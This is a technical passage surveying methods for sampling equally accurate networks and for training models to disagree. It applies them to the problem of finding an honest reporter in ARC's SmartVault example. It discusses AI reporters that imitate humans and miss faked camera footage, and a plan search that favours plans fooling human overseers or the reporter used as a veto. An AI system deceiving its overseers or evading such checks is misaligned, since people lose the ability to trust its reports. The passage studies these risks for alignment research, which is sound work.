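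In the earlier example, the set allowed a log-odds score to fall by 10, enough to reverse a 99% "yes". The most extreme of 1,000 random draws would lower it by only about 0.5, leaving the probability above 98%, so all 1,000 probes would still classify the diamond as present. The ellipsoid formula gives the largest change directly, and the probe that produces it is just as easy to compute, so searching the set for each input is much better than sampling it.

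### Retraining

The standard method for deep networks is to train repeatedly, changing the random starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of examples each time, and to discard any network whose loss is above the ceiling. The resulting networks often lie in different loss basins, but each one requires a full training run.

Retraining samples the set unevenly, because the training procedure's inductive bias makes it produce some kinds of network more often than others. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, from conventional ones, which developers make out of habit or convenience, such as using a popular architecture. They argue that shared conventions make models behave alike even when different developers train them. A thousand reporters trained with different seeds may still share an architecture, start from the same pretrained weights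 and read from the same layer of the predictor. Varying these choices as well takes no more compute per run and removes some of the reasons the reporters might be alike.

In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this sort of similarity in image classifiers that first predict human-named concepts, such as stripes, and then use them to choose a label. They trained ten classifiers with different seeds, all on the same kind of pretrained network. For two easily confused bird species, the concept predictions of different classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

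### Perturbing one trained network

Adversarial weight perturbation starts from a trained network and a single input. For each possible answer, it changes the weights step by step to maximize that answer's probability while keeping the loss below the ceiling. Hsu and du Pin Calmon use it to estimate Rashomon capacity. The method is slow because it must start again for every input.

The method also produces opposite answers without necessarily finding a different way of answering. A weight change that makes an exception for one photograph satisfies the procedure just as well as one that makes the reporter use the predictor's internal information. If the method turns "yes" into "no" on a hidden-tampering input, it may do the same on dim footage of a safe diamond. A successful flip shows that the labels don't determine the answer to that question.

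Dropout takes much less computation. Developers usually use it during training, where it switches off random neurons to prevent overfitting. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) applies it to a trained network instead. Switching off a random set of neurons, or multiplying neurons by random factors near one, produces a new network. The analyst keeps the new network if its loss is below the ceiling.

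The dropout rate has to be low enough for most of these networks to stay in the set. In linear regression with uncorrelated, suitably scaled inputs, for example, the squared-error loss rises by the squared distance from the best weights. Switching off each weight with probability *r* then raises the loss by *r*‖*w*‖² on average, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of staying in the set is at least 1 − *r*‖*w*‖²/ε. With ‖*w*‖² = 1, ε = 0.1 and *r* = 1%, at least 90% of the dropout models belong to the set.

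The paper compared the methods on six small tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Making a network by dropout was 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining, and more than 1,000 times as fast as weight perturbation on the four datasets where the paper compared their speeds. At the same loss, the dropout networks mostly disagreed more than the retrained ones. Retraining found almost no ambiguity on two datasets. Weight perturbation found the most disagreement.

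These results may not carry over to large networks. The paper warns that, when the class of models is very large, dropout may find only networks close to the original and do worse than retraining. Feng and colleagues' results for image classifiers support this. For the same two bird species, the dropout networks had an average concept similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for networks trained from different seeds, and none of the dropout networks for that dataset was accurate enough to belong to the set.

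Large dropout samples can also make disagreement look more important than it is. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained networks to copy another model's answers, much as people train a reporter on human answers. They then drew 5,000 dropout versions at each of ten rates. On a dataset about whether people had moved house in the past year, ambiguity ranged from 40% to 100% at dropout rates of 3% or less, while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Many people received a conflicting answer from at least one network, but each network differed from the original on at most a tiny share of people.

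Scattered changes in individual networks' answers are enough to produce this pattern. If each of 5,000 networks changes its answer on a random 0.1% of inputs, at least one network will change its answer on about 99% of inputs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A direct translator among human simulators would produce a different pattern, because that one reporter would disagree with the others on every case of hidden tampering.

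### Near neighbours and duplicates

Dropout stays in one basin because it moves the weights only a short way. Switching off 1% of them at random moves the weight vector by about √0.01, or a tenth, of its length, while two networks with weight vectors of equal length and unrelated directions are about 1.4 lengths apart. Dropout also moves the weights in a random direction, which in a space of millions of dimensions almost never points towards another particular solution. Larger steps usually raise the loss above the ceiling before they reach another basin. Weight perturbation moves the weights in a chosen direction, but it also has to keep the loss under the ceiling.

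The paper on dropout suggests retraining a few networks first and then applying dropout to each, which adds variety around each retrained network. But if none of the retrained reporters is near a direct translator, even a million dropout copies are unlikely to include one.

Distance between weights is also a poor measure of difference in behaviour. Besides reordering neurons, one can double all the weights into a neuron and halve all the weights out of it. If the neuron uses the common ReLU rule, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, the network still computes the same function. A sampler can therefore find thousands of distant weight settings that all produce the same reporter. Comparing their answers on unlabelled inputs reveals the duplicates.

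Some weights look redundant only because nothing in the available data activates their inputs. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that certain pixels in a handwritten-digit dataset never lit up in their validation images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results. Networks that seemed identical could then give different answers on a new image in which those pixels do light up. The predictor may likewise have a feature that becomes active only during hidden tampering. Retraining would then leave the reporters' weights on that feature at roughly random values, and the reporters would disagree about tampering even though none of them had learned what the feature means.

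### Bayesian posterior sampling

Posterior sampling can in principle cover every basin. It starts with a prior density ρ(θ) over weights, such as the distribution that developers use to initialise a network. Each weight setting then gets a posterior density proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−*L*(θ)), where *L* is here the total log loss over the training data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws from this distribution by adding noise to gradient descent:

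θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/2)∇[*L*(θₜ) − ln ρ(θₜ)] + √η ξₜ.

Here η is a small step size and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. The analyst saves the weights at intervals and treats them as samples. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, but a run has to continue until the samples no longer depend on where it started. Scherlis and Belrose say this takes unrealistically long for deep networks. A shorter run mostly samples from the basin where it began.

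Even a perfect posterior sampler would penalize label errors more heavily than the Rashomon set does. In the earlier example with 50 label errors, a tolerance of 0.0023 nats per question admits the direct translator to the set on equal terms with the human simulator. But posterior density depends on the total penalty, and the translator's penalty of 230 nats lowers its density by a factor of e²³⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁰. The sampler could still draw translators often if they occupied a correspondingly larger volume of weight space.

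Sampling the set uniformly avoids this penalty. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) does so with Gibbs sampling, which redraws one answer at a time while holding the rest fixed. Starting from a baseline model's answers, the algorithm goes through the data and flips each answer with probability one half if the resulting set is still accurate enough. The computation per sample grows linearly with the number of data points. But each sample is a list of answers rather than a model, so it gives no prediction for an unlabelled input. In almost all the lists, the errors will also be scattered, because there are so many ways to scatter them.

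### Adapters and fine-tuned copies

The most capable reporter is probably a fine-tuned copy of the predictor, because fine-tuning can change how every layer processes information. Training hundreds of full copies of a large model would take a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer because it freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices, *U* and *V*, whose product is added to *W*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W* has 16.8 million entries, while *U* and *V* with a rank of eight have about 65,000 between them.

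Feng and colleagues trained ten such adapters side by side on one frozen image network. The adapters took 2.8 GiB of memory to train, compared with 37 GiB for ten full networks, and had 1.2% as many trainable parameters. All ten stayed within the tolerance. Their average concept similarity on the two bird species was 0.61, lower than with random seeds or dropout. The training objective also penalised similar concept predictions, so the adapters alone don't explain the lower similarity.

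With the same number of parameters per adapter, 299 adapters would have fewer parameters in total than four full copies of the network, but computing time still grows with each adapter. Adapters also usually start with *U* or *V* at zero, so every copy begins as the same function, and training may move them all in the same direction. Replacing *U* with *UA* and *V* with *A*⁻¹*V*, for any invertible matrix *A*, leaves the product *UV* unchanged, so adapters with different parameters can also compute the same function.

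Other work on large models has different aims. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) trains eight sets of LoRA weights on the language model Llama2-7B and merges them into one to improve accuracy. Someone testing reporters would keep the eight separate, because merging removes the disagreement. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) studies conflicting predictions from language models after repeated fine-tuning on tabular data. It scores a prediction's consistency by combining the model's average confidence near the input with how much its output varies there. A human simulator could score well on this measure when the camera has been hacked, because it would be confidently wrong about all similar footage.

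A question-answering head is a small network that reads the frozen predictor's state. It takes more compute than a probe but less than a fine-tuned copy. Retraining hundreds of heads is feasible when they are small, and the developer can store the predictor's states once and reuse them. For image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) restricts the variation further, to the final layer. Feng and colleagues object that this explores only a small part of the model space. For reporters, varying only the final layer has the same drawback as applying the ellipsoid formula to that layer alone.

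### How many runs would find a rare reporter

Suppose each training run independently has a chance *p* of producing a direct translator that meets the loss ceiling. The chance that *n* runs include at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 runs when *p* = 10%, 299 when *p* = 1%, and 2,995 when *p* = 0.1%. When *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* runs. Dropout copies of the same network don't count as extra runs because they aren't independent attempts to reach a different basin.

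Nobody knows *p*, and it may be zero. It depends on the inductive bias of the whole training procedure, so an estimate for linear probes provides little information about *p* for fine-tuned copies.

Using a single best guess for *p* in the formula leads to overconfidence. Suppose a developer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%. The average is about 1%, so by the formula, 299 runs would be enough. But 299 runs have a 99.8% chance of finding a translator in the first case and only a 3% chance in the second, or about 51% overall. Further runs raise this chance slowly, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about *p* rather than the luck of the runs. Splitting the runs among several architectures and training methods protects against relying on one for which *p* is tiny.

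The formula also gives an upper bound on *p*. If 299 runs produce no translator, *p* is probably below 1%, since a higher value would have produced one at least 95% of the time. This inference requires the experimenter to recognise a translator, which is possible on a toy problem where they know what information the predictor has. On a real problem, 299 reporters that all answer "yes" could be human simulators, or they could be translators correctly reporting that the diamond is safe.

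### Estimating volume instead of counting runs

If *p* is too small to measure by repeated training, it might be possible to estimate how much of weight space each kind of reporter occupies. Scherlis and Belrose start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move in a given direction before the average KL divergence from its original outputs exceeds a limit, usually 0.01 nats. The region inside this limit is the network's neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood's local volume is the probability that randomly initialised weights would fall there.

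Without the weighting by the initialisation distribution, the volume in *n* dimensions is

*V* = (*S*/*n*) · E[*r*(*u*)ⁿ],

where *u* is a random direction, *r*(*u*) the distance to the edge of the region and *S* the surface area of the unit sphere. The exponent makes the average very hard to estimate. In a network with a million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few hundred random directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, and the plain estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

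Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this in their estimate. They find those directions using the running averages of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already keeps. The corrected estimate is right on average and can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a one in a thousand chance of being a thousand or more times the true value. A larger estimate is therefore almost always more accurate. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the chance of random initialisation producing a network this similar to it is one in 10^(360 million).

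They also compared two image networks, one of them "poisoned" by training it to do badly on a separate set of examples while still fitting its training data. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume, and the difference appeared even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, that training tends to produce behaviours that occupy more of weight space. They doubt the strongest version, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, and favour a weaker one, in which the chance that training ends in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume.

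The method is useful for reporters because it needs inputs but no labels. A researcher could build a direct translator and a human simulator in a toy setting where the truth is known, then measure the volume of each one's neighbourhood on inputs that include hidden tampering. These inputs are essential because the two reporters give the same outputs on the training data, so their neighbourhoods could overlap if measured on that data alone. If the translator's volume were far smaller, this would be some evidence that ordinary training rarely finds a direct translator.

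Estimating *p* from the volumes would take far more precision than the method has. If the weaker hypothesis held and each reporter had one basin, *p* = 1% would mean that the simulator's volume was 99 times the translator's, a difference of two orders of magnitude. For a network like Pythia 31M, an error of one part in a million in the volume's exponent is 360 orders of magnitude. The calculation also suggests that *p* would nearly always be very close to zero or one, because two such volumes would hardly ever be within a factor of 99 of each other. Breiman's retrained networks varied more than this would predict, but each solution may have had many duplicates, and a local volume covers only the region around one of them.

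A small volume doesn't indicate dishonesty either. Scherlis and Belrose interpret it as a sign of complexity, and ARC argues that the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, becomes the more complex one once the predictor's concepts are far enough from human ones.

They also propose measuring the starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, instead of the weights that already show it. The probability of drawing such starting weights would be almost exactly *p*. They suggest estimating it from the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the starting weights alter the final ones. The estimate would still require one example of a direct translator as a starting point.

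## Training models to disagree on purpose

Ordinary retraining finds a direct translator only by luck. A developer can instead change the training loss to reward a reporter for disagreeing with other reporters on unlabelled inputs while still fitting the human labels. Fitting the labels keeps the reporter in the Rashomon set, and the reward for disagreement moves it towards members of the set that ordinary training seldom reaches. The unlabelled inputs must include some examples of hidden tampering, but nobody has to identify them.

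### Two methods for images with a perfect shortcut

The technique comes from work on image classifiers that learn shortcuts. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get all the labels right by looking at the animal or by looking at the ground, and only a picture such as a cow in the desert separates the two. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this example to introduce DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, or heads. The heads share the rest of the network, and each gives its own answer. With two heads, every training step runs a labelled and an unlabelled batch through the network and lowers

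*L*(*f*₁) + *L*(*f*₂) + λ₁ *I*(*f*₁, *f*₂) + λ₂ [KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₀) + KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*₀)].

Here *L* is a head's loss on the labelled batch. *I* is the mutual information between the two heads' answers on the unlabelled batch, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps in guessing the other's. The last term keeps each head's mix of answers, *p*₁ or *p*₂, close to an expected mix *p*₀, usually the mix in the training labels. Without it, a head could lower the mutual information by answering "yes" to everything.

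Minimizing mutual information encourages the heads to rely on different features, which maximizing disagreement would not necessarily do. A head that always gave the opposite of the other head's answer would disagree with it on every input while relying on exactly the same feature. The mutual information between them would be as high as if they always agreed. It reaches zero when the answers are statistically independent, which for an even mix of "yes" and "no" means that the heads disagree on about half the inputs.

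DivDis then has to choose a head. It ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, asks a person to label the top few (16 by default), and keeps the head that gets the most right. A single label was enough on one task, but when tampering is hidden, nobody can reliably provide even one.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the labelled photographs, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, but the unlabelled ones also included birds against the wrong background. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two ordinary networks raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from training the heads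 to differ.

D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) present in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate models one after another. The first model trains normally. The second lowers its loss on the labels plus a weight α times a penalty for agreeing with the first model, added up over the unlabelled inputs. For a yes-or-no question the penalty on one input is

−ln [*p*₁(yes) *p*₂(no) + *p*₁(no) *p*₂(yes)],

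where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities. If the first model is 99% sure of "yes", the penalty is 3.92 when the second is also 99% sure of "yes", and 0.02 when it is 99% sure of "no".

D-BAT is based on the idea that the correct answers on the new inputs come from some function that also fits the training labels. The first model's error on those inputs therefore can't exceed its disagreement with the equally accurate model that disagrees with it most. Training a second model to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first as much as possible gives an idea of how wrong the first might be, and may also produce a model that is right where the first is wrong.

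Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where two yes-or-no features both match the label throughout training and the first model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled inputs are spread evenly over the feature combinations missing from training, a second model that minimises the D-BAT objective uses only the other feature. The proof depends on having unlabelled inputs in which the two features conflict. For reporters, the features would be what the footage shows and what the predictor represents, and hidden tampering is one case where they conflict.

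They also built image datasets with two perfectly correlated features. In one, every digit had its own colour. In the others, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. In the test images, the features were no longer perfectly correlated, and the correct label depended on the harder feature. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and then for D-BAT.

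| Easy feature | Harder feature | Unlabelled images like the test images | Unlabelled images of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape of a digit | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit | Coat or dress | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digit | Car or truck | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |

Ordinary training did little better than guessing, because the network learned the easy feature and ignored the harder one. D-BAT recovered the harder feature well when it was fairly simple, such as the difference between coats and dresses. The gain was smaller for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. That gain nearly disappeared when the unlabelled images paired the digits with animals and other objects instead of vehicles. DivDis scored just over 75% on a similar task with digits and vehicles.

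These results date from 2022 and concern features that a person can see in the picture. The information a direct translator reads from the predictor may be much harder to extract than the shape of a truck. Tests on models with known latent knowledge give more direct evidence on whether it is.

### When the unlabelled data are wrong for the method

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both methods depend heavily on how often the two features conflict in the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the features conflict on every unlabelled input, since it rewards disagreement on all of them. DivDis works best when they conflict on half, since independent answers would differ that often.

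Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle images when used away from its best setting. Benoit and colleagues explained why with a two-dimensional example using linear classifiers. When the features conflict on every unlabelled point, a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence produces a second model whose boundary is halfway between the two features, so it uses a blend of both. Tuning the weight on disagreement or adding more models didn't make up for a poor match between the method and the data.

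If the features almost never conflict in the unlabelled data, both methods do no better than chance, because disagreement on that data no longer favours the harder feature. This is the most likely situation for reporters. A developer who collects a large batch of plans and footage should expect most of it to be free of hidden tampering, and a direct translator and a human simulator agree on all the untampered examples.

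### Why the disagreement rate needs a baseline

Suppose a developer trains a second reporter to contradict the first, and it does so on 90% of new inputs. That rate means little on its own, because a large network might have learned to contradict the first reporter on 90% of familiar inputs too.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, aim to detect when a model's inputs have changed so much that it may no longer work, for example when a hospital's patients have changed since its diagnostic model was trained. Starting from a trained model *f*, they train a *constrained disagreement classifier*, a second model that must fit the training labels but contradict *f* on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. They weight each new input by 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the size of the batch. Contradicting *f* on the whole batch therefore counts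 for slightly less than getting one more training label right, so fitting the labels takes priority.

A single classifier rarely contradicts *f* on every input where contradiction is possible. The method therefore removes the inputs on which the first classifier contradicted *f*, trains another on the rest, and repeats this up to five times. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one classifier contradicted *f*. This is the ambiguity measure with *f* as the baseline model, except that the classifiers are deliberately trained to disagree with *f*.

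The method then repeats the procedure 100 times on batches of the same size from held-out familiar data. If the new batch produces a higher rate than 95 of those runs, the test reports a shift. On familiar data it gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

The comparison works because models can learn to disagree more easily on unfamiliar inputs. A familiar held-out input resembles many labelled ones, so a model that gets those right will usually get it right too, unless it memorises an exception. The labels constrain the model less on an unfamiliar input, so it has more room to disagree there while still getting the labelled inputs right. In tests with ten new inputs, the method detected a change of hospital in cancer images 97% of the time, compared with 10% for disagreement within an ordinary ensemble. On a new test set of everyday photographs, where the change is subtle, the method detected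 it 37% of the time and the ensemble 23%. With 50 photographs, these rates rose to 83% and 74%.

With enough training, however, a large network contradicts *f* on every input in either batch, so both disagreement rates reach 100% and no longer differ. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early. They suggest stopping when disagreement on familiar data is around 50%, and they also stop if accuracy on held-out labelled data falls by more than 5%.

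In their photograph experiments, *f* was more accurate on the inputs where no classifier had contradicted it, and its accuracy on these inputs rose as they added classifiers. The classifiers therefore disagreed with *f* disproportionately on inputs that it got wrong.

This test has a weakness when applied to reporters, because it responds to any unfamiliarity. Plans by a stronger AI might be longer than those in training, or use the robot arms in a different order. The test could then detect a shift even if every plan left the diamond alone. A better baseline would be a batch of the stronger AI's plans whose outcomes people had checked by hand. If forced disagreement were much higher on unchecked plans than on checked ones, the novelty of the plans alone would not explain the difference.

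The test's results also depend on the class of models. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points separated by a curved boundary. Straight-line classifiers that fit the training points all give the same answer far from those points, so the test detects nothing there, even though the classifiers may all be wrong. Very flexible curves disagree even close to the training data. Similarly, a linear probe may be too simple to disagree about tampering, while a fine-tuned copy of the predictor could disagree about almost anything.

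### Using disagreement to bound the error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use forced disagreement to put a ceiling on how often a model is wrong on new inputs. Let *h* be the model and *h*′ a second model, the critic. The *disagreement discrepancy* is how much more often they disagree on new inputs than on old ones:

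Δ(*h*, *h*′) = (disagreement on new inputs) − (disagreement on old inputs).

If *y*\* is the function that gives the true answers, then disagreeing with *y*\* is the same as being wrong, so

error on new inputs = error on old inputs + Δ(*h*, *y*\*).

Nobody can compute the last term, because the new inputs have no labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic to agree with *h* on old inputs and contradict it on new ones. They assume that the critic achieves at least as large a discrepancy as the truth does:

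Δ(*h*, *y*\*) ≤ Δ(*h*, *h*′).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs is then at most

(measured error on old inputs) + (measured Δ(*h*, *h*′)) + √[(*n*ₒ + 4*n*ₙ) ln(1/δ) / (2*n*ₒ*n*ₙ)],

where *n*ₒ and *n*ₙ are the numbers of old and new inputs. The square root allows for chance variation in the samples.

An unrestricted critic could disagree with *h* on every new input, which would make the ceiling on *h*'s error 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to a linear function of either the network's learned features or its output scores. Earlier work suggests that such functions can be very accurate on shifted data, so if none of them disagrees much with *h*, *h*'s error is probably low. On image datasets, the version that uses output scores gave a valid ceiling in 98.9% of cases where training had not deliberately made old and new inputs look alike. Four earlier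 methods, which aim for the closest estimate rather than a safe one, overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of those cases. However, the ceiling was about 15 percentage points from the true error on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the other methods.

The assumption is more doubtful for a reporter. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that it would fail more often when training makes a network's features for old and new inputs indistinguishable, because a linear critic can't then contradict *h* on the new inputs without also contradicting it on the old ones. For networks trained this way, the output-score version was valid in only 75% of cases. Hidden tampering can have the same effect, because a human simulator's features may contain only what the footage shows. A linear critic built on those features may rarely contradict the reporter, and the ceiling will then be too low.

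Rosenfeld and Garg also argue that the truth is unlikely to be the worst case for *h*, because nobody chose the new inputs to make *h* fail. In the SmartVault, though, the search picks plans whose footage people would like, which favours plans that fool them. If the developer also used the reporter to veto bad plans, the search would favour plans that fooled the reporter.

Even a valid ceiling wouldn't show that the critic was right. A critic that contradicts a human simulator on ten harmless scenes satisfies the assumption just as well as one that contradicts it on ten cases of hidden tampering.

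### Ten tampering cases in a thousand

Suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabelled cases. In 500 the diamond is safe and visible, in 490 a robber visibly takes it, and in the other 10 someone has taken it and faked the footage. The first reporter is a human simulator. The developer wants the second to be a direct translator, which would contradict the first on exactly the 10 tampering cases.

If both reporters are 99% sure of every answer, the average penalty under D-BAT is 3.92 for a second simulator, 3.88 for a translator, and 0.02 for a contrary reporter that gives the opposite answer in all 1,000 cases. Nearly all the possible reduction in penalty therefore comes from contradicting the first reporter where it was right. If the batch held only the 10 tampering cases, the translator's average penalty would be 0.02.

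DivDis does little better. The mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit between two identical simulators and 0.93 bits between a simulator and a translator. To bring the mutual information to zero, the second reporter would have to contradict the first on about 500 cases, at least 490 of which are ordinary.

The labels might prevent this. If the 990 ordinary cases closely resemble the labelled ones, a reporter can't easily get them wrong while getting the labelled ones right. Disagreement would then be easiest to learn on the 10 unusual cases, and stopping training early might keep most of it confined to them. If all 1,000 cases come from a stronger AI and look different from the training data, this protection is much weaker.

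Even if forced disagreement picked out all 10 cases of tampering, the overall disagreement rate might not rise enough to show it. Suppose a constrained disagreement classifier contradicts the first reporter on 5% of familiar cases. In 1,000 familiar cases it would contradict about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the cases are independent. In the new batch it would contradict about 60 (5% of the 990 ordinary cases plus the 10), which is within normal variation. If the familiar rate were 1%, the counts would be about 10 and 20, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the test would probably detect the difference. Using small batches doesn't solve the problem, since a random 50 of the 1,000 cases would contain no tampering about 60% of the time.

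The error bound is also too coarse. With 100,000 held-out labelled questions, 1,000 new cases and δ = 0.01, the square-root term alone is 4.9 percentage points, while the simulator's true error on the new cases is 1%.

### Choosing and searching for inputs

A developer can improve these odds by making tampering a larger share of the batch. Discarding the 490 visible thefts, on which both reporters answer "no", raises that share from 1% to 2%. To raise it much further, the developer needs some way to guess which cases involve tampering.

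The first reporter's uncertainty is a poor way to rank cases. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives a small example in which a model that has learned a misleading feature is most confident, and wrong, on the inputs where that feature misleads. Ranking cases by a human simulator's uncertainty would put dim and blurry scenes at the top and the most convincing fakes at the bottom.

Disagreement between models is a better signal, and measuring it may not require running many models on every case. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared how different vision models represent the same image. For each image, they found the 50 most similar training images according to each model and measured how much those lists overlapped. They then trained a small network to predict the overlap from one model's representation. Its predictions correlated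 with the measured overlap at 0.70 to 0.77. A developer could use a similar predictor to rank millions of cases by likely disagreement with little compute. But the predictor would be trained on disagreements among existing models, so if those were all human simulators, it would rank cases by how much human simulators disagree on them.

Another option is to generate inputs. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) uses an image generator to make pictures for an ensemble to disagree about, because suitable real ones can be expensive to collect. A related paper, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), reports that using many more unlabelled pictures helped only a little, leading 1% to 7% more of the models to stop relying on colour in a test on images of coloured shapes.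 The paper also reports that ensembles with more disagreement had lower average accuracy, so a developer has to check that each reporter still meets the loss ceiling.

The SmartVault's predictor already serves as a generator, so a developer could search for action sequences on which two reporters disagree most. After each round, the developer could add the sequences found to the unlabelled batch and train another reporter on them. The search should vary the actions instead of editing the predictor's internal state, because the predictor might never produce the edited state itself.

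A search like this needs two reporters that already differ in a relevant way. If both imitate a human, the search would find only scenes that one judges more cautiously than the other, and further rounds might never get close to scenes with undetectable tampering.

### Disagreement that reflects no knowledge

For a yes-or-no question, training a reporter to disagree with a confident one amounts to training it on the opposite answer. D-BAT's penalty and the losses used by Ginsberg and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and Garg all reduce to this. A large network can fit almost any labels, including these reversed ones, so it can learn to answer "no, the diamond is gone" for any new case, regardless of what the predictor represents.

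Demanding variety among many reporters doesn't rule this out. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *n* unlabelled inputs there can be 2*n* − 1 models, every two of which disagree on at least half the inputs, with none right on more than half. For example, if the correct answer is "no" in each of two cases of hidden tampering, three reporters can answer yes–yes, yes–no and no–yes. Every pair disagrees on at least one case, and the only missing pattern is no–no, which the translator would give.

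A reporter can also produce disagreement by a simple rule. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs is easier than learning a new feature. In the vault, a reporter could learn to answer as a human would when the plan is in the old style, and to give the opposite answer when it is in the stronger AI's style. This reporter would fit every label and contradict the human simulator on every new case, including all the hidden tampering. It would flag each of the 10 fakes in the worked example, even though its answers would not depend on whether the diamond was still there.

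Some checks would expose such a reporter. If it has memorised particular cases, it will stop disagreeing on cases it didn't train on. If it recognises the new style of plan, it will still disagree on those cases, but it will be wrong about new-style plans whose outcomes people have verified. A developer could also train a third reporter to disagree using only the actions and footage, without the rest of the predictor's state. If it disagreed just as often on held-out cases, the second reporter's disagreement would be no evidence that it used anything hidden. If the second reporter disagreed more often, that would suggest it did use something hidden, but less conclusively, because the full state might make new cases easier to recognise.

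None of these checks rules out a reporter that behaves sensibly on everything people can verify and arbitrarily elsewhere. Inductive bias, a network's tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others, counts against getting such a reporter. Benoit and colleagues found that training for disagreement still tends to produce models of the sort the network learns easily. They also showed how much this bias matters by training two kinds of network with D-BAT on the same labelled photographs. With one set of unlabelled photographs, a simple fully connected network reached 89% accuracy and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, reached 57%. With another set, the first fell to 55% and the second rose to 77%. On harder datasets, training five models instead of two made no meaningful difference.

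Forced disagreement therefore works when the feature a developer wants is the easiest for the model to learn after training has ruled out the one it learned first. In the image datasets, digit shape was the easiest way to fit the labels once the network could no longer rely on colour. But once a reporter can no longer imitate an ordinary observer, imitating a more suspicious one may be much easier than translating the predictor's knowledge. ARC warned against seeking diversity for its own sake, and a reporter could satisfy a demand for diversity by imitating a suspicious observer who doesn't know where the diamond is.

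## How equally accurate networks differ and err together

Ordinary retraining, with no reward for disagreement, sometimes produces networks that match on familiar data but behave very differently elsewhere. It also produces networks that all make the same mistake, sometimes in the same experiment.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

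McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence made from another sentence's words usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. HANS includes pairs where this shortcut fails. The table shows how often the worst, average and best copies rejected five kinds of invalid inference. The example sentences are invented to match each kind.

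| Kind of pair | Invalid inference | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added phrase | "The cook by the singer saw the guests", so "The guests saw the singer" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Subject and object swapped | "The cook saw the singer", so "The singer saw the cook" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Clause after a word like "unless" | "Unless the cook slept, the guests left", so "The cook slept" | 14% | 41% | 70% |
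| Passive | "The cook was helped by the singer", so "The cook helped the singer" | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Either-or | "The cook slept, or the guests left", so "The guests left" | 0% | 0% | 3% |

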